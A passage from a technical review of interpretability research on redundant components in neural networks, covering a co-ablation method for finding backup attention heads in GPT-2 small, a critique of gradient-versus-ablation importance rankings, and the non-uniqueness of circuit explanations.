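2. Remove S, then remove u as well, and record how the logits change between these two steps.
3. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 2.

In symbols, if z is the list of logits and its subscript shows what has been removed,

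score(u) = size(z_S − z_S,u) − size(z₀ − z_u).

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the intact model and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change.

If the primary set S contains one input to a gate and u is another input, the score is positive for OR, negative for AND and zero for a sum. It is also positive for a majority of three, where noising or denoising one input at a time does not reveal the redundancy. For a majority of five, S must contain two of the copies before removing a third could change the answer.

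The score also distinguishes the three cases that illustrated self-repair earlier. When the primary component is removed, a component that starts adding a fact gets a positive score and one that stops opposing it gets a negative score, although both produce the same self-repair. A component that always adds the same fact gets zero, so CoAx finds backups but misses components that are redundant all the time.

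*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score based on a single component in the intact model can always find a backup. Its example is an output q + (1 − q)b, where b is the backup's activity and q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. In the intact model, b has no effect on the output and the gradient with respect to b is zero, just as for a component that is never used. The output equals b once the primary set is removed.

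The main test used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name-mover heads reduced the correct name's lead over the other name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers as the primary set, CoAx ranked the other 141 heads. The next table compares CoAx with other scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

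| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating a head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating a head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Similarity of a head's activity to the name movers', intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in the gradient score after removal | 0.938 |
| Growth in the ablation effect after removal (CoAx) | 0.941 |
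| Change in direct contribution to the correct name after removal | 0.971 |

Comparing the two conditions works much better than testing in either one alone, and it works almost as well with gradients as with ablations. The AUC somewhat overstates performance because there are so few backups. CoAx's top eight heads included four of the eight backups, and its top 20 included six. Researchers originally identified these backups by removing the name movers, which also favours any score based on the same removal.

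Other tests depend less on the labels. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. With these as primary sets, the AUC fell to 0.40, so damage in general does not explain the result. The researchers also removed the name movers and froze CoAx's top eight heads at their normal outputs so these heads could not compensate. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when random heads were frozen instead, although the random result varied widely.

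Adding CoAx's top eight heads to an incomplete circuit brought its response to the loss of the name movers closer to the full model's, reducing the gap from 0.47 to 0.24. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18. Finally, the researchers compared removing the name movers and CoAx's eight heads with removing the name movers and the known backups. The correct name's lead differed by 0.99 logits between the two, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads, though the model's full output was considerably closer than with random heads. CoAx seems to find real backups, but not all of them.

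The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight models outside the GPT-2 family, heads chosen by CoAx completed an induction circuit better than random heads did. In five of those models, they also beat the next-strongest induction heads.

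The method takes little compute. After the clean run, it needs one shared run and two runs per candidate, or 283 runs for the 141 heads, each over the full set of prompts. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Users must also already know the primary set, which is a harder requirement to meet than the compute.

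### Do gradients overvalue redundant components?

The gradient method in the OR-gate test understated the importance of redundant heads. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, claims that gradients can also overstate it. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had four layers, with four heads and one MLP per layer, for a total of 20 components. Training lists had three to seven numbers, and test lists had eight to eleven. Ten random seeds produced usable models for sorting, and nine did for reversal.

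Ye's gradient score measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in a component's weights, which makes it different from gradient scores used to explain a single output. Ye ranked components by this score and by ablation, meaning the drop in accuracy after replacing a component's output with its average. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where individual seeds ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Components that ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation are "Gradient Bloats", and those with the opposite mismatch are "Hidden Heroes". On sorting, the Bloats were mostly in the second layer and the Heroes in the last.

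Removing one Bloat at a time from the sorting models lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by an average of 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that ratio uses the average loss from one component instead of the sum of the individual losses. The sorting models averaged 3.5 Bloats among their attention heads. If the joint test removed that many, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times as large. That excess is still substantial, but it varies between seeds. In one model, the average individual loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, less than twice as much.

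The accuracy measure may also exaggerate the effect, because an answer counts as correct only if every number in the list is right. Several components could each contribute different information and leave some margin for error, so that the model still answers correctly without any one of them but fails without several. Ablating them together would then reduce accuracy disproportionately even if no component duplicated another.

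The larger problem is that Ye measures a component's true importance by ablating it alone, which undervalues redundant components. Removing the two strongest Bloats from each sorting model lowered performance by an average of 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two strongest Heroes, though the results for Bloats varied widely. The gradient's high rankings for Bloats may therefore have been correct, because these components matter as a group.

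The results are compatible with the OR-gate test. The unit in that test was completely saturated, whereas the sorting models got between 22% and 36% of the test lists wrong, so their loss could still respond to changes in the weights. Gradients were also generally larger in earlier layers, and Ye suggests this is an effect of position, independent of importance. That could explain why Bloats cluster near the input, with or without redundancy.

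Ye argues that gradients should work best on simple tasks, so the mismatch should be worse in real language models. The difference between sorting and reversal suggests that the task matters, but two tasks and one small architecture cannot establish a trend. Ye also takes the fact that one head in the last layer was a Hero in seven of ten sorting models as a sign of a stable role. However, heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, and the 17 Hero labels in that layer average more than four per head, so the chance that some head would reach seven by luck is about one in four. The experiments show that gradient rankings and single ablations can disagree and that both can misrepresent a group. They do not show that gradients usually overvalue redundant components, and Ye leaves testing for the pattern in models such as GPT-2 to future work.

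### When several circuits fit equally well

Because of redundancy, a search can return different circuits that are equally accurate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common this is in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or of two inputs. It contained 85 circuits that each gave the right answer on every validation input when run on its own. The circuits had an average of 536 possible interpretations each, which assign different combinations of logic gates to the neurons.

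A stricter test starts with a proposed algorithm and checks whether swapping internal values between inputs changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed perfectly. These included some for each algorithm, so the test did not single out one explanation of the network.

The number of interpretations grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, a search of only the final layers found 3,209 valid circuits.

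These counts overstate the number of competing explanations, because adding an unnecessary edge to a working circuit can produce another working circuit. An OR gate with two inputs has three perfect circuits (either input alone, or both), but only the two single-input circuits are minimal. Those two are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit does not decide between them. Méloux and colleagues also report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They leave open whether the same holds in large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why.

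A unique explanation may not be necessary. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. An explanation can similarly be useful if it predicts or helps to control a network's behaviour. The claims we can make about a circuit therefore depend on the test it has passed.

In a majority vote over three inputs, any two inputs form both a sufficient set and a blocking set, as with the voted copies. The circuit {1, 2} therefore passes both the usual accuracy test and the completeness test that Chen and colleagues use, which removes the circuit from the model. Passing both tests doesn't show that the third input is irrelevant.

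An older and stricter definition of completeness, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues, exposes the missing input. It requires the circuit and the full model to respond the same way when the same parts are removed from both. Without input 1, the circuit {1, 2} fails, but the full model still gives the right answer using inputs 2 and 3. Only the circuit with all three inputs passes. Checking every removal is impractical in a large model, so researchers can usually claim completeness only for the removals they have tested. CoAx's completion test, for example, covers the loss of the name movers.

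If a researcher finds one accurate circuit, its components are enough to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts, with the chosen corrupted values and threshold. The researcher can use the circuit to predict the behaviour while the model is intact, but removing it may not disable the behaviour, because components outside the circuit may still produce it. If repeated searches return different circuits, an edge that appears in only some of them may be an interchangeable copy. Researchers can test this by removing the edge together with its possible substitutes.
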